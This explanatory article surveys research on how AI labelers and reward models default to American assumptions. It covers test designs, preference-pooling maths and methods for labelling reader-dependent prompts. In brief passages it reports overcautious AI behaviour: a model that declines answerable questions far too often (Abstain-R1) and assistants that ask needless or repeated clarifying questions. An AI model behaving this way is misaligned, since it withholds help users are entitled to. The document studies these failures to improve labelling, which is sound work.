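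Two native speakers and two AI models searched each answer for cultural and language errors. Native speakers then checked what the others had found, and an error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. In all, 44 native speakers took part, and the final dataset has 7,470 marked errors.

The researchers then asked ten models to find the errors and scored them with F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the passages a model marked that really contained an error, and recall is the share of all the errors that it found:

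$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 46.5% and a recall of 55.4%. More than half of the passages it marked were not in the list of agreed errors, and it missed nearly half of the errors on the list. Its F1 score, which falls if either precision or recall is low, was 0.51 out of a possible 1.

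Even that score may be too high, because earlier Gemini and GPT models helped find the errors, and the list probably contains many that their successors would also notice. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no model caught more than 48% of them. The best F1 on these errors was 0.26, but that is probably too low, since a real error that only an AI model had found would count as a false alarm.

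Some of the errors are wrong facts that a reader could look up, such as the wrong month for the start of the school year. Others are wrong connotations, where a statement may be true but has the wrong associations for local readers. For example, a story set in Indonesia might describe the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The six best models found 38–69% of wrong cultural facts, 25–55% of wrong connotations, and only 19–31% of the places where an answer left out essential cultural context.

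Definitions and examples of each kind of error raised Gemma 4's recall from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%. When the examples covered only wrong facts and language mistakes, recall fell for four of the five subtler kinds of error. A rubric made up of factual checks could therefore make a labeler slightly worse at noticing subtler errors.

Choosing between two answers may be easier than finding every error in one, and a short factual answer has less room for a wrong connotation than a story does. JuICE also can't show an American preference, because the kinds of error differed between countries and the countries' scores aren't comparable. It does show that a developer needs local people to check the answers in a test, particularly long answers.

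### A lenient judge can look biased towards a country

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' ratings of images with those of American and Chinese people, and did not find that the models defaulted to American judgments. Six models, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, rated 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture on a scale from 1 to 5. Five American and five mainland Chinese raters scored the same images. The questions asked for an evaluation, and the two groups of raters often disagreed. For instance, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many people in China associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

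On average, the models' ratings were 1.37 points away from the American ratings and 1.03 points away from the Chinese ones. Much of this difference seems to come from the models' leniency. Only 6–16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2, whereas the Americans gave low scores to many of the Chinese images. A model that rarely gives a score below 3 will be closer to the more generous group, whether or not its ratings reflect that group's tastes.

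Leniency doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers told the six models to rate as Americans, five still gave Chinese images ratings closer to the Chinese raters' scores. Showing the models five example ratings from Americans moved their ratings slightly further from the American scores. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

The researchers chose many of the images because they expected the two groups to disagree, and they used only ten human raters, so the lean towards China may not hold for other material. Comparing a labeler with only one group can be misleading. A test should also use pairs of answers where possible, because even a judge that gives everything high marks has to pick one of the two.

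### A test for labelers

To test whether a labeler defaults to US assumptions, a developer can collect questions whose correct answers differ between the United States and another country, and write one answer for each country. The two answers should match in length, tone and detail so that they differ only in which country they fit. For example, "Household sockets supply about 120 volts" and "Household sockets supply about 230 volts" differ only in the number. If the American answer were longer, the test would also measure length bias. People from each country should check that their country's answer is correct and sounds natural.

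The labeler should then judge each pair with the first country named, with the second country named, and with no country named. The first two runs show whether it has learned the facts about each country, and the third shows which country it assumes by default.

Every run needs to present the answers in both orders, as in *BabelJudge* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges. Many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Across both orders, a labeler that always did so would choose the American answer exactly half the time and appear balanced.

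Repeating the test in another language shows whether the default changes with the language. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, gave four AI judges 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of preferences flipped relative to the English versions, and every judge was most accurate in English. But when the two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly called a tie, and otherwise they picked the Chinese answer more often. A judge can therefore be more accurate in English without preferring English answers. A developer should also run the English pairs twice, because some verdicts will change between runs in the same language.

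Changing the language of a question can replace one regional default with another. When Tan and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese, 38–48% of ordinary answers leaned towards East Asia, and 8–14% still leaned towards the West.

Finally, people from both countries should label the same pairs without knowing which country the question came from. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. A model told to answer as a local person is a poor substitute for real labelers. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far models' survey answers were from those of real people in six countries. When GPT-5 was told to answer as a French person, its answers were closer to those of Americans (a distance of 75) than to those of French respondents (159).

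### An example with counts

Suppose a developer tests a labeler on 200 questions, each with an American and an Indian answer. A question in English could easily come from either country, while one in Hindi probably comes from India. The invented results below show how often the labeler chose the same answer regardless of which one it saw first.

| Prompt | American answer both times | Indian answer both times | Choice changed with order |
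|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States named | 190 | 2 | 8 |
| English, India named | 8 | 178 | 14 |
| English, no country | 118 | 32 | 50 |
| Hindi, no country | 44 | 104 | 52 |

When the prompt names the country, the labeler reliably chooses the right answer on 190 and 178 questions, so it has most of the facts it needs. When the prompt names no country, the labeler makes a stable choice on 150 of the English pairs and picks the American answer in 118 of them (79%). A labeler with no preference for either answer would pick the American one about 75 times, give or take 6, so chance can't explain the result. Missing knowledge can't explain much of it either, because the labeler consistently chooses the American answer on only eight questions when the prompt names India.

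In Hindi, the labeler still chooses the American answer in 44 of 148 stable pairs (30%). It could have misunderstood the Hindi in some of these, so the developer should rerun the Hindi prompts with India named. If the labeler then gets nearly all of them right, the 44 choices came mostly from defaulting to the United States.

Now suppose groups of Americans and Indians label the English pairs. On the 150 pairs with a stable choice, the labeler agrees with the American majority on 116 (77%) and with the Indian majority on 40 (27%). It suits American readers fairly well but usually chooses the wrong answer for Indian readers. A developer who reported only the average, 52%, would miss this difference and might conclude that the labeler was guessing.

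The developer should also repeat the test with a third option, "it depends on the country". The models in Wang and Suresh's study used American frameworks far more often in English when they had to give only one answer, so a labeler may default less strongly to American assumptions when it can decline to choose. If the real labeling task has no such option, the forced choices better predict the labels the labeler will produce.

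### Where the American default comes from

The most common explanation for these assumptions is that models learn from so much English web text. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites research suggesting that training data and developers' choices represent languages and regions unevenly, making English-language and Western perspectives especially prominent. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) has more direct evidence about judging. Two reward models built on Llama and Gemma, which learned mainly from English text, had a notable bias towards English, while one built on the Chinese model Qwen scored answers most consistently when the prompts were in Chinese. The researchers suspect that the language mix of the original training text is responsible, but they compared only a few models.

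Results for Chinese models also fit this explanation. Wang and Suresh found that Chinese models used American frameworks in English at least as readily as American models did. *The American Ghost in the Machine* reports that when the prompt named no country, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave survey answers much closer to Americans' (a distance of 52) than to Chinese people's (258). The company's location therefore can't be the main cause. But Chinese developers may have trained their models partly on American models' answers, which would pass on the default even without American web pages.

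Training on web text could bias a labeler toward American answers even if the labeler makes no assumption about where the reader lives. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour text that is more predictable to them. If "120 volts" appears more often than "230 volts" in a model's training text, the model may favour the American answer because it is more predictable.

The location of human labelers is another plausible cause. All of HelpSteer2's annotators were in the United States, so a reward model trained on their labels would learn to prefer American answers when the prompt names no country. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Lee and colleagues had no access to the companies' training text or information about their labelers, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two. A developer can separate them by running the labeler test on the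 same model before and after preference training. If the share of American answers rises, preference training strengthened the American default.

Product settings are the easiest cause to test. An instruction to be brief can remove the sentence that mentions other countries, and web search can bring in American sources. The developer can change one setting at a time and rerun the same 200 questions. A large drop in American choices would mean the developer could fix much of the problem without retraining the labeler.

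### When an American default is reasonable

An even split between American and Indian answers isn't always the right target. If 90% of a product's users live in the United States, someone who asks about socket voltage is probably American. Asking every user to name a country would inconvenience nine people for every one it helped. If the product is available only in the United States, the American answer is correct.

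This argument works better for a chatbot's answers than for training labels. A single AI labeler tends to make the same assumption every time, so even if many users live elsewhere, the reward model's training data may not reflect them at all. Developers also reuse preference data, so they may later use labels that suited one product's users to train a model for people elsewhere.

The largest group of users may be a minority. If 40% of users are American and no other country has more than 15%, the American answer is the best single guess but could be wrong for as many as 60% of users.

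A developer can often keep the default and avoid most of the harm by having the answer name the country. Let p be the share of users who are American, L the harm when someone unknowingly gets another country's answer, and c the cost of a few extra words. Naming the country is worthwhile when:

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If 90% of users are American and a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as the extra words, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so naming the country is better even for this mostly American audience. An Indian reader who sees "120 volts in the United States" still lacks the Indian figure but knows to look for it.

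The developer can also have the labeler choose between "120 volts" and "120 volts in the United States" as answers to a question that names no country. If the labeler regularly prefers the shorter answer, its labels will train models to leave the assumption unstated.

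## Estimating what is lost when AI labels replace human ones

A developer who finds that an AI labeler favours American answers still needs to know how much other readers lose as a result, and how much they would have lost even with human labels. We can calculate both in an invented example with two groups of readers.

### One pair of answers, two groups of readers

Suppose X and Y are two correct answers to the same question. Group A makes up 70% of readers, and 80% of its members prefer X. Group B makes up the other 30%, and 20% of its members prefer X. In a representative sample, the share who choose X is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels will score X higher than Y by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

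This table counts readers as satisfied if they get the answer they prefer.

| What the model does | Satisfied in A | Satisfied in B | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives X | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Always gives Y | 20% | 80% | 38% |
| Gives X 62% of the time and Y otherwise | 57% | 43% | 53% |
| Gives X to A and Y to B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The share of satisfied readers is 18 percentage points lower when the model always gives X than when it gives each group its favourite. Group A gets X either way, so the whole loss falls on group B, whose satisfaction drops by 60 points. Copying the pooled split instead helps B, but it lowers A's satisfaction by 23 points and the average to 53%, because the model's answers still don't depend on the reader's group.

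These percentages treat every mismatch as equally harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the grants out helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly, but a comparison doesn't record that difference. In our example, Y becomes the better single answer if a mismatch harms a reader in B more than about 2.3 times as much as one in A, even though the labels would still favour X by 62 to 38.

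*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses as distortion, which is the best average utility a model could have achieved divided by the average utility it achieves after training. If getting the preferred answer has a utility of 1 for a reader in A and 3 for a reader in B, always giving Y yields an average utility of 0.86 and always giving X yields 0.74. A model that always gives X then has a distortion of 0.86 / 0.74, or about 1.16.

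### Why the gap matters when the winner stays the same

If an AI labeler replaces the people and chooses X 95% of the time, the score gap rises to ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and B's preference almost disappears from the labels. X was already ahead, so a developer who checks only which answer scores higher will see no change.

If the trained model always gives X, readers are no worse off than with human labels. But training may stop before that point. At the mathematical optimum, training multiplies the odds of X over Y by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table's figures are for a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

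| β | Human labels: X given | Human labels: B satisfied | AI labels: X given | AI labels: B satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 43% | 95% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 36% | 99.7% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 20% | Almost 100% | 20% |

The choice of labeler makes a large difference to B when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, even accurate human labels nearly eliminate Y. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse and show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Without any penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer. Their alternative penalty reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model's preferences by about 29% and 41% in two language models. But matching preferences more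 closely can satisfy fewer people. At β = 1, the model trained on AI labels satisfies 61% of all readers, compared with 53% for the one trained on human labels, because AI labels push the model further towards the majority's answer.

With AI labels, a reward model's inflated preference for X can also outweigh an improvement to Y that both groups might value. Suppose one version of Y includes a useful security warning that adds 1 point to its score. That version beats X by 0.51 points with human labels but loses by 1.94 with AI labels.

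A larger gap can also speed up training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives scores with low variance to the answers a language model is likely to write, even if it ranks those answers perfectly. If X and Y are equally likely, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap. This variance is 0.06 with human labels and 2.17 with AI labels.

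The minimum training time in their theorem grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance across prompts. If every prompt were like this one, the minimum would be about 3.3 times as long with human labels as with AI labels. In a mixed set, a contested prompt has much less influence than a clear-cut one under human labels, but can have the same influence under AI labels. Developers often rescale scores before training, which cancels the effect if AI labels stretch every gap equally, but not if they mainly stretch gaps on contested prompts.

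### Borda count with a third answer

The reward model ranks two answers by majority preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when labels depend on hidden context, it ranks three or more by Borda count, which measures how often each answer beats the others. Adding a third answer can therefore change which one comes first.

Suppose we add Z, a wordier version of Y. Everyone prefers Y to Z, and everyone makes the same choice between X and Z as between X and Y. The AI labeler also always prefers Y to Z, and it chooses X over either of them 95% of the time.

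| Answer | Average wins, human labels | Average wins, AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 95% |
| Y | 69% | 53% |
| Z | 19% | 3% |

Y now ranks first under the human labels because it wins every comparison with Z, even though 62% of readers prefer X. The AI labels still rank X first. Inflated gaps can therefore change the ranking, and in this case the change helps the majority. The ranking also depends heavily on which answers the developer sampled.

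*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count and so has the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. The Borda ranking and the ranking by average value agree if hidden context disturbs the value of every answer in the same random way, as ordinary inattention might. A reader's country doesn't meet this condition, because it can make one answer useless and leave another unaffected.

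### The error one reward model can't remove

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a related limit on predicting individual choices. When labels come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error. More data or a larger model won't remove it. Their lower bound on the average penalty per label is:

$$\mathcal{L} \;\ge\; 2\rho K\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar{p}_k)\right] + H$$

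K is the number of groups, ρ is the smallest share any group can have, and p̄_k is group k's average probability of preferring the first answer. H is an entropy term for the randomness in the data. The bound rises as the groups' preferences diverge. In our example, K is 2, ρ is 0.3 and the variance of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.09, so the first term is about 0.11.

We can also calculate the penalty exactly, using the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice.

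| Predicted chance of choosing X | Penalty on its own training labels | Group A | Group B | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62%, from pooled human labels | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 95%, from AI labels | 0.20 | 0.64 | 2.41 | 1.17 |
| 80% for A and 20% for B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pooling the human labels raises the average penalty per label by 0.16 compared with knowing the group. The reward model trained on AI labels has a penalty of only 0.20 when the developer tests it on more AI labels. Tested on real readers' choices, its penalty is 1.17, which is worse than the 0.69 the developer would get by predicting 50% every time. A low penalty on held-out AI labels is therefore no evidence that a reward model predicts people well.

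Experiments suggest that separating groups can recover some of this loss. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) separated the groups during reward learning in a controlled, noise-free test. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the difference between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Shen and colleagues learn several reward functions from ordinary preference pairs without recorded groups, but this only works if the labels contain the groups' disagreement, and labels from an AI that almost always chooses X contain little of it.

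### What AI labelers add to the loss

The 18-point loss comes from pooling the labels and giving everyone one answer, so representative human labels would produce it too. An AI labeler adds to the loss if it favors the answer fewer readers prefer. If it had chosen Y 95% of the time, a model that learned to always give Y would satisfy only 38% of readers, a further loss of 24 points. An AI labeler that defaults to American preferences could cause this kind of added loss in a product whose users mostly live elsewhere.

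Such mistakes also don't cancel out over many labels. If a labeler assumes the wrong country on 2% of prompts, a million labels will contain 20,000 errors of the same kind.

Using several AI models helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges made errors on the same preference pairs. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ̄, they provide about as much evidence as this many independent judges:

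$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

The study's main set had ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, found that a majority vote of eight AI judges was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

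Human labels can also show who disagrees. In a representative sample of 100 readers, 38 would choose Y, 24 of them from group B. A developer who recorded the groups would notice that most of B prefers Y. An AI labeler asked 100 times might choose Y five times, but the developer would have no one to ask about those five choices. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the preferences in AI labels no longer trace back to a sample of people.

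An annotator in Delhi can report that an answer about American sockets is wrong for India. If an AI labeler's labels for the same prompt are nearly unanimous, the prompt looks easy, and a filter that keeps only pairs with high agreement will keep it. A developer may therefore never learn that the prompt needs local annotators.

Disagreement between AI models can give some warning that people will disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree much more on texts that divide people. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges agreed on only 74% of overall choices. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 86% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality, such as detail. Much of their disagreement was about how important each quality was, so a panel of models may help find disputes about presentation.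 It will miss a dispute about the reader's country if every model assumes the same country.

AI labelers can also be less decisive than people. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared people's choices between designs with choices simulated by language models. The simulated choices were usually more evenly spread than the real ones, though in rarer cases people split evenly and the models didn't vary at all. An AI labeler that chose X 50% of the time would produce a gap of zero, hiding A's preference as well as B's. The 95% in our example is only illustrative, so a developer has to measure the rate for their own labeler.

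### When a human pool is no better

A small or unrepresentative group of people can lose as much as an AI labeler. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for comparing them. If k labelers estimate how a group would judge something, their expected squared error is:

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

Here μ is the average bias, V is the variance of a single estimate and γ is the correlation between labelers' errors. Adding labelers reduces only the last term. For our example with independent labels, the formula gives these typical errors (the square root of the MSE) in estimating the share of readers who prefer X, which is 62%.

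| Labeler | 3 labels | 30 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all readers | 28 points | 9 points |
| Group A only | 29 points | 19 points |
| Group B only | 48 points | 43 points |
| AI labeler that chooses X 95% of the time | 35 points | 33 points |

Three random readers do better than the AI labeler, but a panel drawn only from B would not, however large. Preference datasets often have about three annotators per item, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes, and three random readers would include nobody from B 34% of the time. It is also hard for outsiders to tell how representative a company's annotators are. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis finding that reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

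Majority voting makes human labels more like the AI ones. If 25 random readers vote on each such pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, X wins in about 89% of pairs. The score gap is then about 2.1, which is closer to the AI labeler's 2.94 than to the 0.49 from individual labels.

An AI model can also do much better when a developer asks it to estimate how a group would respond. Amin and colleagues asked GPT models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For women, one estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments. In our example, an AI model that estimated 70% would be off by only 8 points, about as accurate as asking 37 random readers.

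The comparison was about toxic comments, and the models were told which group to consider, whereas an ordinary labeler chooses the better response without knowing who will read it. Amin and colleagues expect AI estimates to be worse for rare or very specific groups. In the medical survey, models prompted to play doctors from particular countries failed to reproduce those doctors' views. Labels from people in small countries or specialised professions may therefore be the hardest to replace.

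An AI labeler judged checkable facts more accurately than an untrained crowd in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, but people did better than language models working alone on the objective pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The result depends on how skilled the people are and whether they can look things up, so a developer shouldn't assume that either kind of labeler is more accurate on facts.

### Measurements that would decide between them

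The most important missing number is how often ordinary prompts resemble our example. If 5% do and everyone agrees on the rest, the average loss across all prompts is 0.9 points overall and 3 points for B. Most of the legal, medical and cultural studies deliberately chose prompts where places differ, so we can't use them to estimate this percentage. To estimate it, a developer would need a random sample of real prompts, with enough readers from each group labeling the same pairs.

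The AI labeler and the developer's usual annotators should then label the same pairs. For each of the two, the developer can measure how far its choices are from each group's and how often it prefers an answer that the group rejects. Local experts should check the factual core separately, because an AI labeler and a human pool can agree by sharing a mistake. The simulations in *AltRA-Test* (2026), a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, include this case.

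The analysis should count each pair once rather than count every vote separately. When Hossain and colleagues treated ten AI judges' votes as independent, they found a significant difference in 79% of their samples from one category of prompts. Treating each pair as one observation reduced this to 52%.

After training, the developer can measure how much worse the model serves a minority group than a model trained for that group would. Xu and colleagues call this loss minority regret. In our example, B's regret is 60 points if the model always gives X. B's regret could differ greatly between models trained on labels from two labelers, even if the labelers are equally accurate on average.

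### Following the labels into a trained model

*Who Should We Listen to More?* reports the closest existing experiment. An AI model received descriptions of invented people and predicted which answers each one would prefer. The researchers trained language models on these predictions, on the dataset's labels, or on a mixture, then tested how well each model predicted preferences on new comparisons. Replacing a carefully chosen 20% of the AI labels with the dataset's labels closed 75–86% of the average gap in performance between training on only AI labels and training on only the dataset's labels.

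That difference was probably only a point or two, since the best method beat its closest competitor by 0.3 to 0.5 points, a lead that made up roughly a quarter of the difference. An ordinary AI labeler might lose more, because it has no description of the reader. The preferences were also synthetic, so the study doesn't show how much real groups would lose. Thirteen people ranked some of the trained models' answers, but none of those answers came from a model trained only on AI labels.

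*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* used a small set of human labels to estimate and subtract an AI labeler's bias during training. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, the corrected models came close to one trained entirely on human labels. The correction targets pooled human preferences, so in our example it would move the AI labeler's 95% back towards 62%. It would remove the loss the AI labeler added, but not the 18-point loss from giving everyone the same answer.

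*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings and found that the models behaved differently. It used 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. However, the ratings came from people rather than AI, and they covered qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness, not code or law.

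None of these studies asks readers from different countries or with different levels of expertise to judge a model trained on AI labels for supposedly objective prompts. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same preference pairs, using AI labels for one copy, the developer's usual human labels for another, and labels from each reader's own group for a third. Readers from each group would then compare the models' answers without knowing which labels each model was trained on.

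## Labelling a prompt whose best answer depends on the reader

When the better answer depends on the reader, the easiest remedy is to give labellers a new instruction, such as to favour answers that ask for the missing fact or state which readers they suit. Adding the reader's country or experience to the prompt takes a little more work. Labelling facts and presentation separately adds a second judgment per pair, and recruiting labellers from the groups concerned means paying people. Recording a split between groups takes the most work because it requires many labels from each group on the same pair.

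A new instruction helps only if one of the candidate answers asks a question or states its scope. Models write few such answers unprompted, so a developer will usually have to generate one deliberately. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but they rarely respond by asking the user.

### Rewarding a question

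Asking the user a question makes sense when a short reply would determine the best answer, the user can supply it, and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. "Which country do you rent in?" meets all three conditions, but "Which statute governs your tenancy?" fails the second because few tenants know. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which trains a model to ask about coding tasks, rewards questions that the user can answer, that matter to the task, and that the request hasn't already answered.

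Ordinary preference labels put clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the labeler compares a complete answer with a question that hasn't yet led to one. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed judging a question by the answer it leads to. Each annotator replies to the question, reads the model's next answer and checks whether it fits what they meant. The response that satisfies the most annotators is preferred, and ties go to the direct answer.

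One way to label such a prompt is to prefer the response that eventually satisfies the most labellers, and to break ties by choosing the one that needs fewer turns. Suppose six labellers assume the United States and four assume the United Kingdom when they read "What is the drinking age?" The answer "21" satisfies six of them. "Which country?" satisfies all ten after one more turn, so it ranks higher. "21 in the US, 18 in the UK" ranks highest because it satisfies all ten without a reply. For 17 + 25, "42" ranks above any question for the same reason. In tests with simulated users and small models, this method raised F1, a measure of how well the answers matched the ones users expected, by 4–5%.

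Real users like being asked questions, but they check the answers less carefully afterwards. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied, and half got a reply immediately. Everyone saw one sound answer and two that each broke a stated requirement.

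| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling sound answers from faulty ones, since acceptance rose by about as much for both. The decisions were imaginary. The answers that followed questions were also tailored to the replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of tailoring. Even so, a labeler who rewards a question about the tenant's country needs to check the notice period in the answer that follows, because the tenant may not check it.

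Asking for clarification too often can also make conversations worse. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer ambiguous factual questions from simulated users. Telling it to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and final accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. The share of conversations with no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question dropped from 32% to 25%. A more selective prompt raised that share to 39%, though the researchers had refined the prompt on conversations from the same test sets.

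People notice when an assistant repeats its questions. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants. A model trained on rewards for how the whole conversation turned out raised satisfaction by 17.6% over the untrained model and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. A version that was only told to ask questions took about 6% longer than the untrained model, and one participant complained that it asked the same questions "over and over". The trained model wasn't selective enough either. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions and about 28% of clear ones.

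Labels therefore need to penalise needless questions as well as reward useful ones. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that was not penalised for declining answerable questions declined far too many, and its accuracy on them dropped sharply.

Where a chatbot places its questions matters too. Sayres, Hao and colleagues found in an early round of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) that only one of ten people directly answered questions scattered through long replies, and some thought the questions were rhetorical. In the final round, 130 people compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asked for context in a separate column. They found the second more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time.

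### Rewarding a stated scope

Naming the country, as in "120 volts in the United States", works well when the prompt has one sensible default or the product makes it hard for the user to reply. Wang and Suresh recommend putting the assumed jurisdiction at the start of the answer, which helps readers who skip the end.

Asking and stating the scope can be compared directly. Let p be the share of users whom the default suits, c the cost of reading the extra words, q the cost of answering a question first, and r the cost to everyone else of having to ask again. Asking first is better when:

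$$q < c + (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose that reading a note on the default answer's scope takes a user 1 unit of effort, answering a question takes 10 and making a second request takes 20. Asking is then worthwhile only when the default would be wrong for more than 45% of users. This assumes that users notice the note and that the default does no harm before they do. For a drug dose, a wrong default could do enormous harm.

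There is little direct evidence that stated assumptions help users. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the incomplete questions to three AI research agents. Most often, the agents didn't detect that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't detected the missing details.

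That result doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have noticed the gap mainly when it was large, so those questions were already harder. The scoring also compared each answer with the original, complete question. An answer about the wrong country would lose points whether or not it named the country, although naming it would let a reader quickly see that the answer didn't apply.

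A labeler can also reward scope statements too freely. For underspecified questions, *AbstentionBench* (2025) passes a response that asks for clarification or gives several perspectives, and fails one that gives a single answer with no disclaimer. The rule is usable, but applying it to training labels could produce chatbots that recite the drinking age in thirty countries or add "laws vary" to everything. A labeler should credit a scope statement only when it names the fact that changes the answer. If the answer would need more than two or three versions, a clarifying question or one clearly marked default is easier to read.

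### Giving the labeler the reader's context

A developer can copy the socket question, add "The reader lives in India" to one copy and "The reader lives in the United States" to the other, and have both labelled. This works whenever a short fact about the reader determines which answer is better. Each copy has to keep its added sentence in the training data, because otherwise the reward model would receive opposite labels for the same prompt.

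Context seems to help most when labelers use it as a checklist. Malaviya and colleagues had people check each answer against every point of context before giving an overall preference. When one answer satisfied more points than the other, raters agreed 77–83% of the time, compared with 71–76% across all pairs judged with context. The share of judgments based on surface qualities such as style was also 5 to 7 percentage points lower when raters had context. People considered only about 76% of the machine-written context questions important, so a developer should delete the rest before they distract labelers.

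Models answer much better when they are told a fact about the reader than when they have to find it in the chat history, and this is true of more than location. Okite and colleagues tested a range of details, including age, health and religion. Across all of them, four models gave a fitting answer 49–57% of the time when a long chat history contained the clue, and 95–96% of the time when the researchers stated the detail outright.

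A name or language is a bad substitute for knowing the reader's country. Someone called Priya who writes in Hindi may live in Chicago and need to know about 120-volt sockets. If neither the user nor the product has supplied the country, the developer should label several versions of the answer rather than guess the country.

The added text should also give the labeler facts about the reader rather than a role to play. The judge prompt in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a user who likes detailed, expert-level answers, and the judge chooses the response that user would prefer. This is reasonable for testing style, but a labeler who followed it could choose a polished answer with the wrong tax rule. For law and medicine, the source matters as much as the country, since models followed regional medical guidelines far more often when given the matching article.

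### Labeling facts and presentation separately

Separate labels for correctness and presentation are useful when both answers are correct, or when an appealing answer may contain an error that is easy to miss. The labeler first checks whether the core facts in each answer are correct in the stated context, then uses presentation to choose only between answers that pass.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why one overall label is risky. Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 72% accepted a faulty paragraph when it matched a preference they had just expressed, compared with 59% when it dealt with something the assistant hadn't asked about. In the smart-lock task, the answer could recommend a lock that readers could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive a week too late. Matching the reader's preference seems to have made the missed deadline easier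 to overlook.

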